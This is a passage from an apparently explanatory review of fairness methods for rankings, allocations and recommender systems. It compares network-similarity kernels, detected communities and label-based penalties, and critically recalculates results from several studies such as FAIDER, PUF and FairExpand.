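This ordering makes sense given the number of conditions each penalty imposes. Balancing an artist's exposure across nine countries requires a ranking to satisfy eight conditions, while balancing it across 2,785 individuals requires 2,784. The best kernel imposes at most 18, and several of these are close to the eight country conditions because most friends share a country.

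Louvain clusters did about as well as the kernel, which weakens the case for the kernel on this kind of data. Clustering is simpler, and with nine well-separated countries, few people are on the border between groups, where a graded similarity would help. The researchers also tried a second clustering algorithm and three values of Louvain's resolution, which controls cluster size. Louvain with its default resolution of 1 did best. The best kernel had 17 dimensions, almost twice the number of countries. A designer without labels would probably have picked that Louvain setting, but would have had less reason to pick 17 dimensions.

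On Deezer, the kernel and the Louvain clusters did no better than the individual-level penalty, and all three did far worse than the penalty with labels. The researchers attribute this to the sparse network, because people use Deezer mainly to listen to music and make few connections there. That may be part of the reason, but Deezer's users still had about half as many links each as Last.fm's. The assortativity of 0.02 seems a better explanation. If friends are no more likely than strangers to share a gender, more friendships of the same kind would not help infer anyone's gender.

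The researchers point out that the kernel penalty at least did no worse than the individual-level penalty. This only partly reassures a designer who is unsure about a network, because calculating assortativity requires labels, and without them the designer cannot tell whether the network resembles Last.fm or Deezer. On a network like Deezer, the kernel penalty could fall steadily as β rises while users lost most of the utility they would lose under full equality and the gap between women and men stayed wider than it needed to be.

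### Why two networks are not enough

The two networks lie near opposite ends of the scale, so their results were predictable without an experiment. A network kernel would be expected to capture country when nine in ten links stay within a country, but not gender when links are unrelated to gender. A network with an assortativity of 0.3 or 0.5 would have been more informative, because theory gives only wide bounds there.

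The networks also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. One has nine groups, defined by country, and the other has two, defined by gender. One also has twice as many links per user as the other. Testing two attributes on the same network would have separated some of these effects. For example, if Last.fm users' genders had been available, the same kernel could have been tested on a strong pattern and a weak one with everything else unchanged.

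A useful control would be to shuffle the friendship links at random and run the kernel again. Any penalty that makes users' rankings more alike will reduce the gap between countries to some extent, even if it groups the wrong people. The individual-level penalty partly serves as this control, but it imposes thousands of conditions, while the kernel imposes 18. A kernel from a shuffled network would impose the same number as the real one, so comparing the two would show how much of the gain comes from the actual friendships.

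Reporting the best settings favours both the kernel and the clusters, because those settings were chosen using the labels. This probably has little effect on the Last.fm ordering, because homophily there is so strong. Even the best settings failed on Deezer, so the negative result there is more convincing than the positive one on Last.fm.

Last.fm users in different countries may also have good reasons to want different music, such as songs in a language they understand. Equal exposure across countries would then give them less of the music they want, with little benefit in return. Country is a convenient label for testing whether a kernel finds groups, but before using the penalty, a designer would need to decide whether an artist should be equally prominent in all nine countries.

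### Newer studies with and without labels

As of December 2026, no later ranking study appears to have repeated this comparison between a network kernel and a penalty that uses the true labels. Newer studies differ in their baseline, measure or aim.

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) holds back users' gender during training and uses it only for testing. It includes several methods that normally require labels, but gives them cluster labels made by grouping users by their behaviour. The comparison is fair because none of the methods has the true labels. However, it includes no results for methods trained with the true labels, so it cannot show how much fairness a designer loses by not having them. The fairness score is also different. The researchers train a classifier to guess users' gender, and count a recommender as fairer if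 the guesses are worse. This measures how much the system reveals about gender and does not directly measure how unevenly it shows any particular item.

In deployment, a designer who has no labels cannot use them for scoring either. The designer can have a classifier guess each item's group and count the guesses, but Jaenich (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, warns that such counts become unreliable when the data differ from those used to train the classifier. Jaenich instead uses quantification, which estimates each group's share of a ranking without relying on every individual guess. It outperformed existing methods for several sensitive attributes, including ones with more than two groups. This work concerns groups of ranked items, but a designer using a kernel for users also needs an independent check.

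A method from November 2026 uses labels and neighbourhoods together. In *FAIDER*, Wu and He (2026) work with language models that recommend films. For each user, the method looks up other users with a very similar viewing history but a different gender. It then builds the list one film at a time, choosing the candidate with the highest value of

log-probability − λ × disparity

The log-probability reflects how strongly the model favours the film. The disparity is the largest distance in meaning between the list so far and the reference films of those neighbours. λ rises by 0.0475 if a finished list's disparity exceeds a fixed limit and falls by 0.0025 otherwise. The aim is for no more than 5% of lists to exceed the limit.

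This similar-treatment penalty applies only across groups, much like the cross-group pairs of Berk and colleagues, and never compares group averages. Wu and He evaluate it by changing the gender in a user's profile, keeping the viewing history the same, and measuring how far the recommendations shift in meaning. With the model Llama 3.1 8B on the MovieLens dataset, the shift fell from 0.701 to 0.243, while a standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.402 to 0.397. With FACTER, an earlier method that rewrites the prompt after a violation, the shift was 0.440. Across two datasets and two language models, the penalty produced shifts 20% to 45% smaller than FACTER did.

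The choice of neighbours clearly affected the results. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, the shift on MovieLens for the other model, Qwen3 8B, was 0.598, about the same as FACTER's 0.591. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the shift to 0.474, with a small loss of ranking quality. So even a method that has the labels depends on a good measure of similarity. A threshold that is too strict can leave a user with no neighbours, so the disparity is undefined and the system needs some other rule.

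Wu and He also tested a strict variant that does not return any list over the limit. It produced a larger shift than the softer penalty in three of the four settings. They attribute this to a mismatch between the limit, which compares different users with similar histories, and the evaluation, which compares the same user under two stated genders. The system chose only from films supplied to it, so the experiments did not test the step where the language model proposes films itself.

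Wu and He did not run a version without labels, so their results don't show how much the labels contribute. Such a test would also be hard to interpret with their measure, which is the shift in recommendations when the user's gender is changed. If the language model never received the gender, the shift would be zero. But viewing histories differ between men and women, so the model could still show a film to far more men than women. The group penalty used on Last.fm and Deezer would detect that gap.

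## Allocation experiments with the group labels held back

Liu, Usunier and colleagues also tested the network kernel on two allocation problems: who gets a favourable decision, and who hears a piece of information first. They again hid the group labels and used them only for scoring. Every network had strong homophily, with assortativity between 0.72 and 0.90, so the results don't show how the kernel would perform on a network like Deezer, where it failed in the ranking test.

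### Moving favourable decisions around a network

The first experiment starts with a set of yes-or-no decisions, such as who gets a place on a course, and changes as few of them as possible. Every person's neighbourhood average, the similarity-weighted share of positive decisions around them, must be at least θ, and the total number of positive decisions must stay the same. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The researchers set a minimum instead of adding the kernel penalty because solvers for such programs need linear conditions, and the penalty is not linear.

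Suppose the job centre has two course places and gives them to Ana and Ben. With a similarity of 1 within ethnic groups and 1/3 across them, the neighbourhood averages are 0.75 for Ana and Ben and 0.25 for Carl and Dina. To meet a floor of 0.5, the centre must move one place to the other group, which changes two decisions. Either Ana or Ben can lose a place, and either Carl or Dina can gain one, because all four combinations meet the floor with the same number of changes.

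The researchers raised the floor step by step until no solution existed. The floor cannot exceed the overall share of positive decisions, because that share is the weighted mean of the neighbourhood averages.

| | PolBlogs | Email-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,222 US political blogs from 2004 | 339 people at a European research institution |
| Links | 19,024 (hyperlinks) | 7,066 (emails) |
| Held-back label | Liberal or conservative | Department |
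| Number of groups | 2 | 8 |
| Assortativity | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Highest floor | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Inequality between true groups at the start | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| Inequality between true groups at the highest floor | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Decisions changed | 32% | 29% |

The paper's minimum group size of 100 cannot have applied to Email-EU, because eight departments of that size would need at least 800 people.

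Inequality fell sharply in large part because of the starting point. The researchers gave all the initial positive decisions to selected groups instead of using a real classifier's decisions, so almost any reshuffling would have made the groups more equal.

The published figures for PolBlogs allow a rough check. If one side had all the positive decisions, an index of 0.85 means it had 54% of the blogs. Since the total number of positive decisions stayed the same, changing 32% of the decisions means that 16% of the blogs lost a positive decision and another 16% gained one. Moving the same number of positive decisions to randomly chosen blogs that had none would have lowered the index to between 0.07 and 0.11, without using the network.

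The favoured side would then have kept about 69% of the positive decisions, compared with about 64% under the kernel and 54% if both sides had equal rates. The kernel did better than chance, but by much less than the drop from 0.85 to 0.04 suggests. These are new calculations that assume the index is the squared coefficient of variation, as in the paper's theoretical bounds. The experiment had no random control and did not compare the kernel with detected communities or an individual-level rule.

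Who gained also depended on network position. On PolBlogs, peripheral blogs with few links were more likely to end up with a positive decision, while on Email-EU it was generally well-connected, central people. The program requires neither pattern. The floor applies only to averages, so the solver can choose freely within a neighbourhood, as it could between Carl and Dina. It will tend to pick people whose similarity weights fall mostly on the lowest averages, and their position differs between networks. To keep extra places from going to people who are already central, a designer would have to add a condition.

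### Choosing whom to tell first

The second experiment is the seeding problem described earlier, which uses the independent cascade model of spreading. Finding the seeds that inform the most people is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly on every large network. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which adds one seed at a time, always choosing the person who most increases the expected number of people informed. It reaches at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice, because a given seed adds less the later it is chosen.

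The kernel rule is also greedy, but each new seed is the one that most raises the lowest neighbourhood average. If S is the current set of seeds and p(S ∪ s) lists everyone's chance of being informed once person s is added, the rule picks the s that maximises

min A(K, p(S ∪ s))

The same formula produces two of the three baselines. With the identity matrix as the kernel, it raises the lowest individual chance, which matches how Liu, Usunier and colleagues describe a 2019 rule by Benjamin Fish and colleagues. With a block kernel built from Louvain clusters, it raises the lowest average chance in any detected community. The third baseline maximizes reach alone. None of these rules has a β, so the designer cannot choose how much reach to give up for equality.

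On PolBlogs, the kernel rule left substantially less inequality between liberal and conservative blogs than the baselines did, at every number of seeds. On Last.fm, it left the least inequality between countries once there were more than 10 seeds. On Email-EU, it did better at most seed counts above 20, or 6% of the people in the network. A campaign with only a few seeds therefore has less reason to expect an advantage. The results plot inequality against the number of seeds but do not show how many fewer people each fair rule informs.

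The number of coordinates the researchers picked using the held-back labels matches the number of true groups, which is two for PolBlogs, eight for Email-EU and nine for Last.fm.

### Why detected communities failed on PolBlogs

Using detected communities led to very high inequality on PolBlogs. Liu, Usunier and colleagues attribute this to the clustering algorithm, which wrongly split off small communities with little connection to the rest.

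Suppose the algorithm finds two large communities and ten isolated pairs of blogs, and the budget is five seeds. Whichever five blogs the rule picks, some pair's average chance stays close to zero. The lowest average barely differs between candidates, so the rule has almost no basis for choosing. The kernel avoids this because its neighbourhood averages overlap: nearly everyone is at least slightly similar to everyone else, so each new seed raises nearly every average a little. The rule for individuals should have the same problem as the rule for communities, since a large network usually contains someone the information is very unlikely to reach.

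The failure thus comes from combining clusters with a rule that looks only at the worst-off one. The researchers also tried a softer rule for communities, which maximises

Σᵢ A(K, √p)ᵢ

Here √p is the list of square roots of everyone's chances. Raising anyone's chance increases the total, but the increase is larger for people with low chances. Raising a chance from 0 to 0.04 adds 0.2, while raising one from 0.64 to 0.68 adds only 0.025. This rule clearly outperformed the first community rule on PolBlogs and Last.fm. The kernel still left the least inequality on PolBlogs and Email-EU, but on Last.fm the kernel and this rule were about equal with many seeds.

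However, the communities cancel out of this formula. Replacing everyone's value with their community's average leaves the total unchanged. For example, the hours 4, 2, 1, 1 add up to 8, and so do the group averages 3, 3, 1, 1. The softer rule therefore maximises the sum of √p over individuals, whatever the communities are. This fits the paper's finding that switching to another clustering algorithm made little difference.

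If the code follows the published formula, an individual-level rule that doesn't use similarity matched the kernel on Last.fm. The experiment also doesn't fairly compare kernels with communities, which would require using the same softer objective for both, with the square root taken after averaging.

### What averages over many runs can hide

All these rules use each person's chance of being informed, which is an average over the ways the information might spread. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues show in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (2024) that such averages can make a very unequal campaign look fair. In their example, half the runs inform everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and the other half do the reverse. Both groups have a 50% chance, so a group penalty would be zero, although every run is as unequal as possible.

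Their alternative, mutual fairness, compares the groups within each run. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the two groups that hear the information, it is the average over runs of

1 − |x₁ − x₂|

The score comes from optimal transport, the idea behind the earthmover distance. Moving a run towards equal shares has a transport cost, but changing both shares by the same amount has none. The campaign in the example scores 0. A campaign that informs everybody in half the runs and nobody in the rest has the same average chances, but scores 1.

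The problem also appears in simulations on real networks. On a physics dataset, Chowdhary and colleagues used a seeding rule designed to give two groups the same expected share. With six seeds and a spreading probability of 0.3, the information reached almost nobody in one of the groups in many of the 1,000 runs. On a network of Indian villages, raising the spreading probability from 0 towards 0.5 brought the groups' expected shares somewhat closer together, but mutual fairness fell considerably.

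The kernel rule also misses inequality within individual runs, because it averages over runs before comparing neighbourhoods. How much this matters depends on how often the allocation is repeated. When a ranking system randomises the order at every visit, uneven results cancel out over time. But a notice about a vaccination day may spread only once, and people who missed it gain nothing from having had a fair chance. A designer without labels could compute the neighbourhood averages within each simulated run and penalise their inequality there.

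Mutual fairness is also 1 when no one hears anything, so Chowdhary and colleagues combine it with reach. Their seeding algorithm, S3D, which needs group labels, starts from an existing set of seeds, tries random changes, and returns the best set it finds. In almost all their tests, S3D was the fairest method. It usually had slightly less reach than the others, but in one test reach rose from 83.1% to 87.9%.

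S3D improved fairness over plain reach maximisation most when between 5% and 30% of links crossed between groups. It helped less at about 5%, where maximising reach already meant placing seeds in both groups, and at 40% to 50%, where information crossed between groups on its own. Roughly a tenth of the links in both PolBlogs and Last.fm cross between groups, so maximising reach alone can be expected to leave a gap between the groups.

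### Alpha-fairness for individuals and for groups

The square-root rule belongs to a family of objectives called alpha-fairness, which build a preference for equality into the utility itself and so need no separate penalty. If person i gets a benefit of uᵢ, the objective is

W(u) = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

The objective is the plain total at α = 0, twice the sum of square roots at α = 0.5, and a sum of logarithms at α = 1. As α grows, it comes to depend only on the worst-off person. This α is different from the α in the entropy indices.

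Wang and Chen (2026) introduce a version for groups in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*. It applies the formula to the members of each group to get a group score, then applies it again to the group scores. For α above 1, the first step would give negative numbers, so the group score becomes (α − 1)/Σᵢ uᵢ^(1 − α). At α = 1, the group score is the product of the members' benefits.

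At the job centre, an hour of advice is worth 3 points if it goes to Ana or Ben and 2 if it goes to Carl or Dina. The table shows how each version divides the twelve hours. The first number is the hours Ana and Ben each get, and the second is the hours Carl and Dina each get.

| α | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 and 2.4 | 3.2 and 2.8 |
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
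| 1.5 | 2.8 and 3.2 | 2.9 and 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.7 and 3.3 | 2.7 and 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 and 3.4 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Infinity | 2.4 and 3.6 | 2.4 and 3.6 |

Above α = 1, Carl and Dina get more hours than Ana and Ben because alpha-fairness compares benefits, and each hour benefits them less.

Wang and Chen show that the individual and group versions have the same solution at α = 0, 1, 2 and infinity. At α = 2, for example, a group's score is 1 divided by the sum of 1/uᵢ over its members. The second step takes the reciprocal of each group's score, and adding these gives the sum of 1/uᵢ over all individuals. At these values, a designer without labels can therefore use the individual version and get the same solution as the group version.

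This happens because, at these values, the group penalty ignores who belongs to which group, which makes the result less encouraging. Like the individual penalty, it gives the allocations 5, 5, 1, 1 and 5, 1, 5, 1 the same score, although only the first leaves a gap between the ethnic groups.

Between α = 1 and α = 2, the group version gives a better score to the larger gap between groups. At α = 1.5, maximising it means minimising the total over groups of √(Σᵢ 1/√uᵢ). This total is 2.36 for benefits of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 2.41 for 5, 1, 5, 1, so the first division scores better. This happens because the square root makes two disadvantaged people count for less when they are in the same group than when they are in different ones. The same holds for every α between 1 and 2, because the formula then raises each group's sum to a power below one. Below 1 and above 2, the smaller gap scores better.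 This is another new calculation, and it matters in practice because Wang and Chen test α = 1.5.

### A healthcare budget with predicted benefits

An allocator usually has to predict how much each person will benefit. Wang and Chen study allocation in which a trained model makes these predictions and an alpha-fair rule then divides the budget. They use records of 48,784 patients, of whom 11.4% are Black. Each test problem has 5,000 patients and a budget equal to 30% of the cost of giving each patient one unit of care.

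They score a model in three ways. Prediction error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true benefit. The error gap measures how far this error differs between Black patients and the rest. Regret is the share of the alpha-fair objective lost by acting on predictions instead of the true benefits. These are the results at α = 2 for the larger of their two neural networks:

| What the training minimises | Regret | Error gap | Prediction error |
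|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
| Regret | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| Regret and error gap | 0.129 | 27.2 | 144.5 |
| Regret and prediction error | 0.129 | 27.3 | 129.5 |
| All three | 0.130 | 25.3 | 126.8 |

Training for regret alone produced good allocations from poor predictions, and those predictions were much less even across the two groups. Adding the error gap to the training objective removed most of this unevenness without increasing regret, but so did adding prediction error.

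At α = 2 the allocation rule ignores race, so the error gap is the only part of the training objective that needs race labels. The objective for the fourth row therefore uses no race labels, and its results are as good as the third row's. However, the patient features include demographic data, so race may still have been an input to the model.

Labels helped more in a simulated test with three resources and two groups, one of which was harder to predict. With fairly high imbalance between the groups, training for regret alone left an error gap of 0.176 between them. Adding prediction error to the training objective reduced the gap to 0.150, and adding the error gap computed from group labels reduced it to 0.102.

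Training for regret was most useful with a simple model. With a linear model, regret was 0.193 when training minimised only prediction error and 0.130 when it minimised both prediction error and regret. The advantage also depended on α. At α = 0.5, the larger neural network had lower regret when trained for accuracy alone (0.044) than for regret alone (0.053).

These results are weak evidence about whether Black patients get a fair share of care. An equal error gap means the model is about equally wrong for both groups, and Wang and Chen do not report the groups' average benefits. The benefits are also constructed, half from each patient's number of chronic conditions and half from avoidable medical costs, so the test does not measure any actual improvement in health.

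### Label-free methods that use no kernel

Other methods use a model's errors, rather than similarity, to look for disadvantaged people. Worst-case optimisation trains the model to do well on the part of the population with the highest errors, but noisy records can mislead it. Adversarial reweighting trains a second model to find recognisable kinds of people with high errors, and gives them more weight. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's confidence. In data on reoffending, the gaps in error rates between racial groups were at most 13 percentage points where confidence was below 60%, but 35 to 37 points where it was above 80%. The method therefore uses a model that starts from low-confidence cases to correct one that starts from high-confidence cases.

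*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works with networks. It first trains a model to exaggerate its biases, then trains a new model that gives extra weight to the people the first one misclassified, especially those whose features most affect the first model's error. On credit data, the gap in positive predictions between two age groups fell from 11.9 to 4.7 percentage points, while the best of three other label-free methods reached 10.5. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Zhu and colleagues left out the first stage on this dataset because the results were fairer without it, which a designer without group labels could not have known. None of the three other methods uses a kernel penalty, and Liu, Usunier and colleagues did not test their kernel penalty against worst-case optimisation or reweighting, so we can't tell from these experiments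 which approach is better. Like equalised odds, the error-based methods need a record of the right answer for each person in the training data, whereas a kernel needs only the network.

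## Tests of measures that compare similar individuals

Liu, Usunier and colleagues scored every method in their experiments by the gap between labelled groups. Researchers who want systems to treat similar people alike usually measure only how consistently the systems do so, not the gaps between groups. These researchers' experiments can show that a method makes treatment more consistent, but not that consistency can substitute for group fairness. One ranking study from 2021 did measure group gaps, but it needed data on a sensitive attribute to define who was similar.

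### A score for uneven service to similar users

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a score for recommender systems called Pairwise User unFairness, or PUF. Each user u has a quality score S(u) between 0 and 1, such as the share of ten recommended items that the user turned out to like. Each pair of users has a similarity between 0 and 1, based on what they played, watched or shared in the past. The formula is

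PUF = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(u, u′) × |S(u) − S(u′)|

where m is the number of users. Lower scores are fairer.

As printed, the sum in PUF counts every pair twice, once in each order. PUF can then exceed its stated maximum of 1. For example, it would be 2 for two identical users with quality scores of 1 and 0. Counting each pair once fixes this and makes PUF a plain average over pairs. The published results seem to count each pair once, because the worst case in one synthetic test stayed below 0.2, while a new calculation gives about 0.3 with double counting. When each pair is counted once and there are many users, PUF cannot go much above 0.5, because at most about half of all pairs can include one user who scores 1 and one who scores 0.

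Suppose Ana and Ben have a similarity of 1, as do Carl and Dina, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If their quality scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, PUF is zero, despite a gap of 0.4 between the two ethnic groups. If the scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the two groups have the same scores, but PUF is 0.13. Like the similar-treatment penalties discussed earlier, PUF does not detect gaps between groups whose members are dissimilar.

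### Seven recommenders on four datasets

Rampisela and colleagues computed PUF for seven recommenders on data from Last.fm, the video dataset QK-video and two sets of MovieLens film ratings. They compared it with older measures, including the standard deviation of users' quality scores, which ignores similarity, and UF, which ignores quality. UF includes only pairs of users who are much more similar than average, and increases with the distance between the items they receive. If two such users get different films and like them equally, UF counts this as unfair but PUF does not.

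Kendall's tau is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau for PUF and the standard deviation was at least 0.62 on every dataset. Seven recommenders form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.62 means the two measures put 17 pairs in the same order and 4 in the opposite order. Tau for PUF and UF was between −0.14 and 0.14 on three datasets and about −0.5 on QK-video. The recommender with the best PUF never had the best UF.

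The agreement with the standard deviation is unsurprising. If all users were equally similar, PUF would be proportional to the average gap between two users, an individual-level measure that usually rises and falls with the standard deviation. Weighting by similarity changed the order of the recommenders only somewhat.

PUF also tended to be lower for worse recommenders. On QK-video and both MovieLens datasets, the recommender with the lowest PUF also had the lowest precision of the seven. On QK-video, only 0.4% of the items it recommended were relevant, compared with 1.4% for the best recommender. Hardly any users received useful recommendations, so their quality scores barely differed. This resembles Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone. A designer who minimised PUF without also requiring good recommendations could end up with a recommender like this.

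PUF took 3 to 36 seconds to compute per recommender, UF took about 15 to 23 minutes, and the standard deviation took at most a few hundredths of a second. The datasets had at most 3,600 users to score. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users, so at the same speed a service with a million users would need weeks to compare them all and would have to sample pairs instead.

### Varying quality and similarity artificially

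Rampisela and colleagues varied recommendation quality by first giving all users relevant items, then replacing the lists of 10% of users at a time with irrelevant ones. Fairness should be highest at the start and the end, when all users get equally good lists or equally bad ones, and lowest in the middle. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, kept rising as more users got irrelevant items, and UF hardly changed.

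To vary similarity, Rampisela and colleagues kept one recommender's results fixed and assigned random similarities to pairs of users. PUF fell as the share of dissimilar pairs grew, while the standard deviation stayed constant. With similarities as skewed as QK-video's, the standard deviation was about 0.2 and PUF was almost zero. They conclude that the standard deviation alone can make a system look less fair than it is. The test is weak evidence for this because, when similarities are random, PUF is on average the mean similarity multiplied by the mean gap between users. PUF therefore fell because mean similarity fell, not because similar users got more even service.

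A third test is more convincing because it changed only which pairs were similar. PUF was close to zero when the most similar pairs had the smallest gaps in quality, and clearly higher when they had the largest. UF was about 0.8 in both cases.

### When most users have nobody like them

Even with the least fair arrangement, PUF stayed below 0.2, because the formula divides by the number of pairs and most pairs were not very similar. The earlier example had four users with quality scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Adding 96 users who resemble nobody raises the number of pairs from 6 to 4,950 and lowers PUF from 0.13 to 0.0002, although Ben still gets much worse recommendations than Ana.

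The published figures show a similar effect in real data. We can calculate the average gap in quality between two users from the mean and the Gini index. For one recommender on QK-video, the gap was about 0.06 and PUF was 0.0003, roughly 200 times smaller. For the same recommender on the smaller MovieLens dataset, the gap was 0.23 and PUF was 0.055, about four times smaller.

Rampisela and colleagues regard this as a merit. They argue that dissimilar users cannot expect equally good recommendations, since one may have a short history or tastes that few items match. If hardly any users are comparable, there is little unfairness of this kind to find. But a low PUF can mean either that a system treats similar users alike or that its users have little in common. Dividing by total similarity instead of the number of pairs would distinguish these cases. In the example, the result would be 0.4 with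 or without the 96 extra users. However, this version would be unreliable when few users are similar, and undefined when none are.

Neither version gives any weight to how well the system serves the 96. If most of them belonged to one ethnic group, that group could get far worse recommendations without the score rising. Rampisela and colleagues did not measure gaps between groups, so their experiments cannot show whether this happened.

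### Changing the definition of similarity

Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, checks whether PUF favours recommenders that use the same similarity measure. One of the seven recommenders suggests what similar users liked, and identifies those users by the same cosine similarity that one version of PUF uses. It was never the fairest, coming second on Last.fm, second to last on the smaller MovieLens dataset and last on the larger one. The thesis suggests that two users with the same history may go on to like different things, so the same list can suit one better than the other.

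A simpler explanation for this recommender's PUF ranking may be that better recommenders usually have a higher PUF. Its precision was the lowest of the seven on Last.fm, the second highest on the smaller MovieLens dataset and the highest on the larger one.

The choice of similarity measure affected the scores much more than the order of the recommenders. Replacing cosine similarity with Jaccard similarity, the share of two users' items that they have in common, lowered PUF by about 40% on MovieLens but gave an equivalent ordering. PUF was higher when the thesis defined similarity partly by film genre, because users look more alike by genre than by the exact films they watched, but the order again stayed the same. A designer can therefore use PUF to compare recommenders on one dataset, but a value such as 0.05 means little by itself. All these similarities came from the same user histories,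 so the tests don't show what would happen with an unrelated source, such as friendships.

### Comparing each person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng tested their residual penalty, which compares each person's prediction with the average of their neighbours' predictions, on seven datasets about income, reoffending, salaries, insurance charges and survival. On the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they compared this penalty with the Laplacian penalty, SenSR, SenSeI and iFlipper. SenSR and SenSeI train a model to keep its predictions stable when sensitive features change, and iFlipper edits the training labels of similar people so that they agree more often. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else.

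| Method | Balanced accuracy | People with a residual above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| iFlipper (strongest fairness setting) | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Residual penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |
| Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |

The residual and Laplacian penalties performed almost identically, even though the residual penalty minimises the score itself. The residual penalty had a clearer advantage on salaries, where its typical error was about 5,600, compared with 10,700 for the Laplacian penalty. But the Laplacian penalty made neighbours' predictions much more alike in that comparison. Its weight of 0.1 was the smallest nonzero weight that Zhao and Ng tried, and a smaller one might have closed much of the gap. They don't claim that their penalty is better in general.

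They also measured the average difference between neighbours' predictions directly, so that neighbours above and below a person could not cancel out. At the strongest setting, this difference fell by 25% on Adult, 68% on the reoffending data and 98% on insurance charges. Reductions that large can also remove useful distinctions between people. On the reoffending data, the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 67% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

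People without neighbours are a problem here too, because they are compared only with themselves. Their residual is therefore zero, and they count as consistently treated under the usual score. Only 1.5% of people in the Adult test data were isolated, but at least a quarter were in WHAS, a small dataset about survival after heart attacks. If a quarter of people are isolated and 30% of the whole population has a residual above the tolerance, the rate among people with neighbours is 40%. Zhao and Ng handle this better than PUF does, because they report the share of isolated people and give results without them.

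Widening the neighbourhoods leaves fewer people isolated but means comparing people who are less alike. When Zhao and Ng raised the share of connected pairs on Adult from 5% to 25%, the share of isolated people in the training data fell from 2.9% to 0.4%, and the mean residual rose from 0.15 to 0.22. On salaries, the same change more than doubled the mean residual. They trained a new model for each setting, so the predictions changed as well as the comparisons. Even so, a designer could make a system look more consistent just by choosing smaller neighbourhoods.

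The choice of measure matters even more when the aim is to find individuals whose predictions differ from those of similar people. Zhao and Ng compared their residuals with a 2025 measure by Madeleine Waller and colleagues, which checks how many of a person's nearest neighbours get the same yes-or-no prediction. Scores on both measures improved as the penalty got stronger. But on the reoffending data, before any penalty, there was almost no correlation between which people the two measures flagged. One person had the same predicted label as all five nearest neighbours, yet had a larger residual than 99.8% of people. An auditor using these scores to choose cases for review would pick largely different people depending on the measure.

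Zhao and Ng checked how stable predictions were when race and gender changed, but did not report gaps between the groups' average predictions. They also used sensitive attributes to build the similarity measure. Their experiments therefore can't show that treating similar individuals similarly without using group labels reduces gaps between groups.

### Starting from a few dozen known pairs

Experts can't judge the similarity of millions of pairs, so *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts from only 20 to 50 known similar pairs in a network. It trains a graph neural network, a model that classifies the members of a network using their features and links, with a Laplacian penalty on the known pairs. It then predicts which other pairs are similar, adds the eight likeliest and two random pairs, and trains again, for 15 rounds. Without the random pairs, the method only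 connected members who were already in a known pair.

Salganik and colleagues tested the method on six networks, including academic authors, Amazon products and Flickr users. On the author network, it reduced inconsistency between similar members by 91% but lowered the F1 classification score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.92 to 0.78. InFoRM, which penalises only the known pairs, reduced inconsistency by 75% and scored 0.88.

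The balance score used to compare such trade-offs gives a weight of 0.7 to the share of classification performance kept and 0.3 to the share of inconsistency removed. FairExpand ranked first on five of the six networks in the published results, but recalculating the score from the published averages puts InFoRM first on three networks, FairExpand on two and a method called PFR on one. For InFoRM on the Amazon network, the recalculated score is 0.90 and the published score is 0.69, a difference probably too large to be explained by averaging over several runs.

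The experts in this study were also simulated. Salganik and colleagues computed the "true" similarities from the same features that the model used for classification. In a stricter test, they used half of the features for similarity and the other half for classification. On the network of authors, FairExpand still removed more of the inconsistency than InFoRM (85% compared with 51%) but again lost more accuracy.

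Part of this reduction may come from the random pairs. Pulling random members together makes everyone more alike, including those who are truly similar, much as an individual-level penalty would. A run with only random pairs added would show how much the predicted similarities contribute. The study shows how to spread similarity information, but it did not measure gaps between sensitive groups, so it cannot show whether doing so helps any group.

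### A similarity measure that ignores age

Group gaps did shrink in *Individually Fair Ranking*, the 2021 study that introduced the SenSTIR method. Its main test on real people ranked loan applicants from the German Credit dataset in lists of ten. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted applicants' ages from their other features. Its coefficients define a direction in which those features tend to change with age. The distance between two applicants excludes differences in this direction and in age itself, so applicants who differ only in these ways are at distance zero.

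During training, SenSTIR searches for an altered list of applicants that is close to the real one by this distance but gets very different scores, then penalises the difference. Finding the direction to ignore requires the ages of at least a sample of people, so the method needs some sensitive information even though its penalty never compares age groups.

In a simulated example, each item's relevance was the sum of two features, capped at 5, but the second feature was always recorded as zero for items from a minority group. An ordinary ranker gave minority items much lower scores than equally relevant majority items. With a strong enough penalty, SenSTIR stopped using the second feature. Ignoring this direction removed the unfair difference, but also discarded accurate information about majority items.

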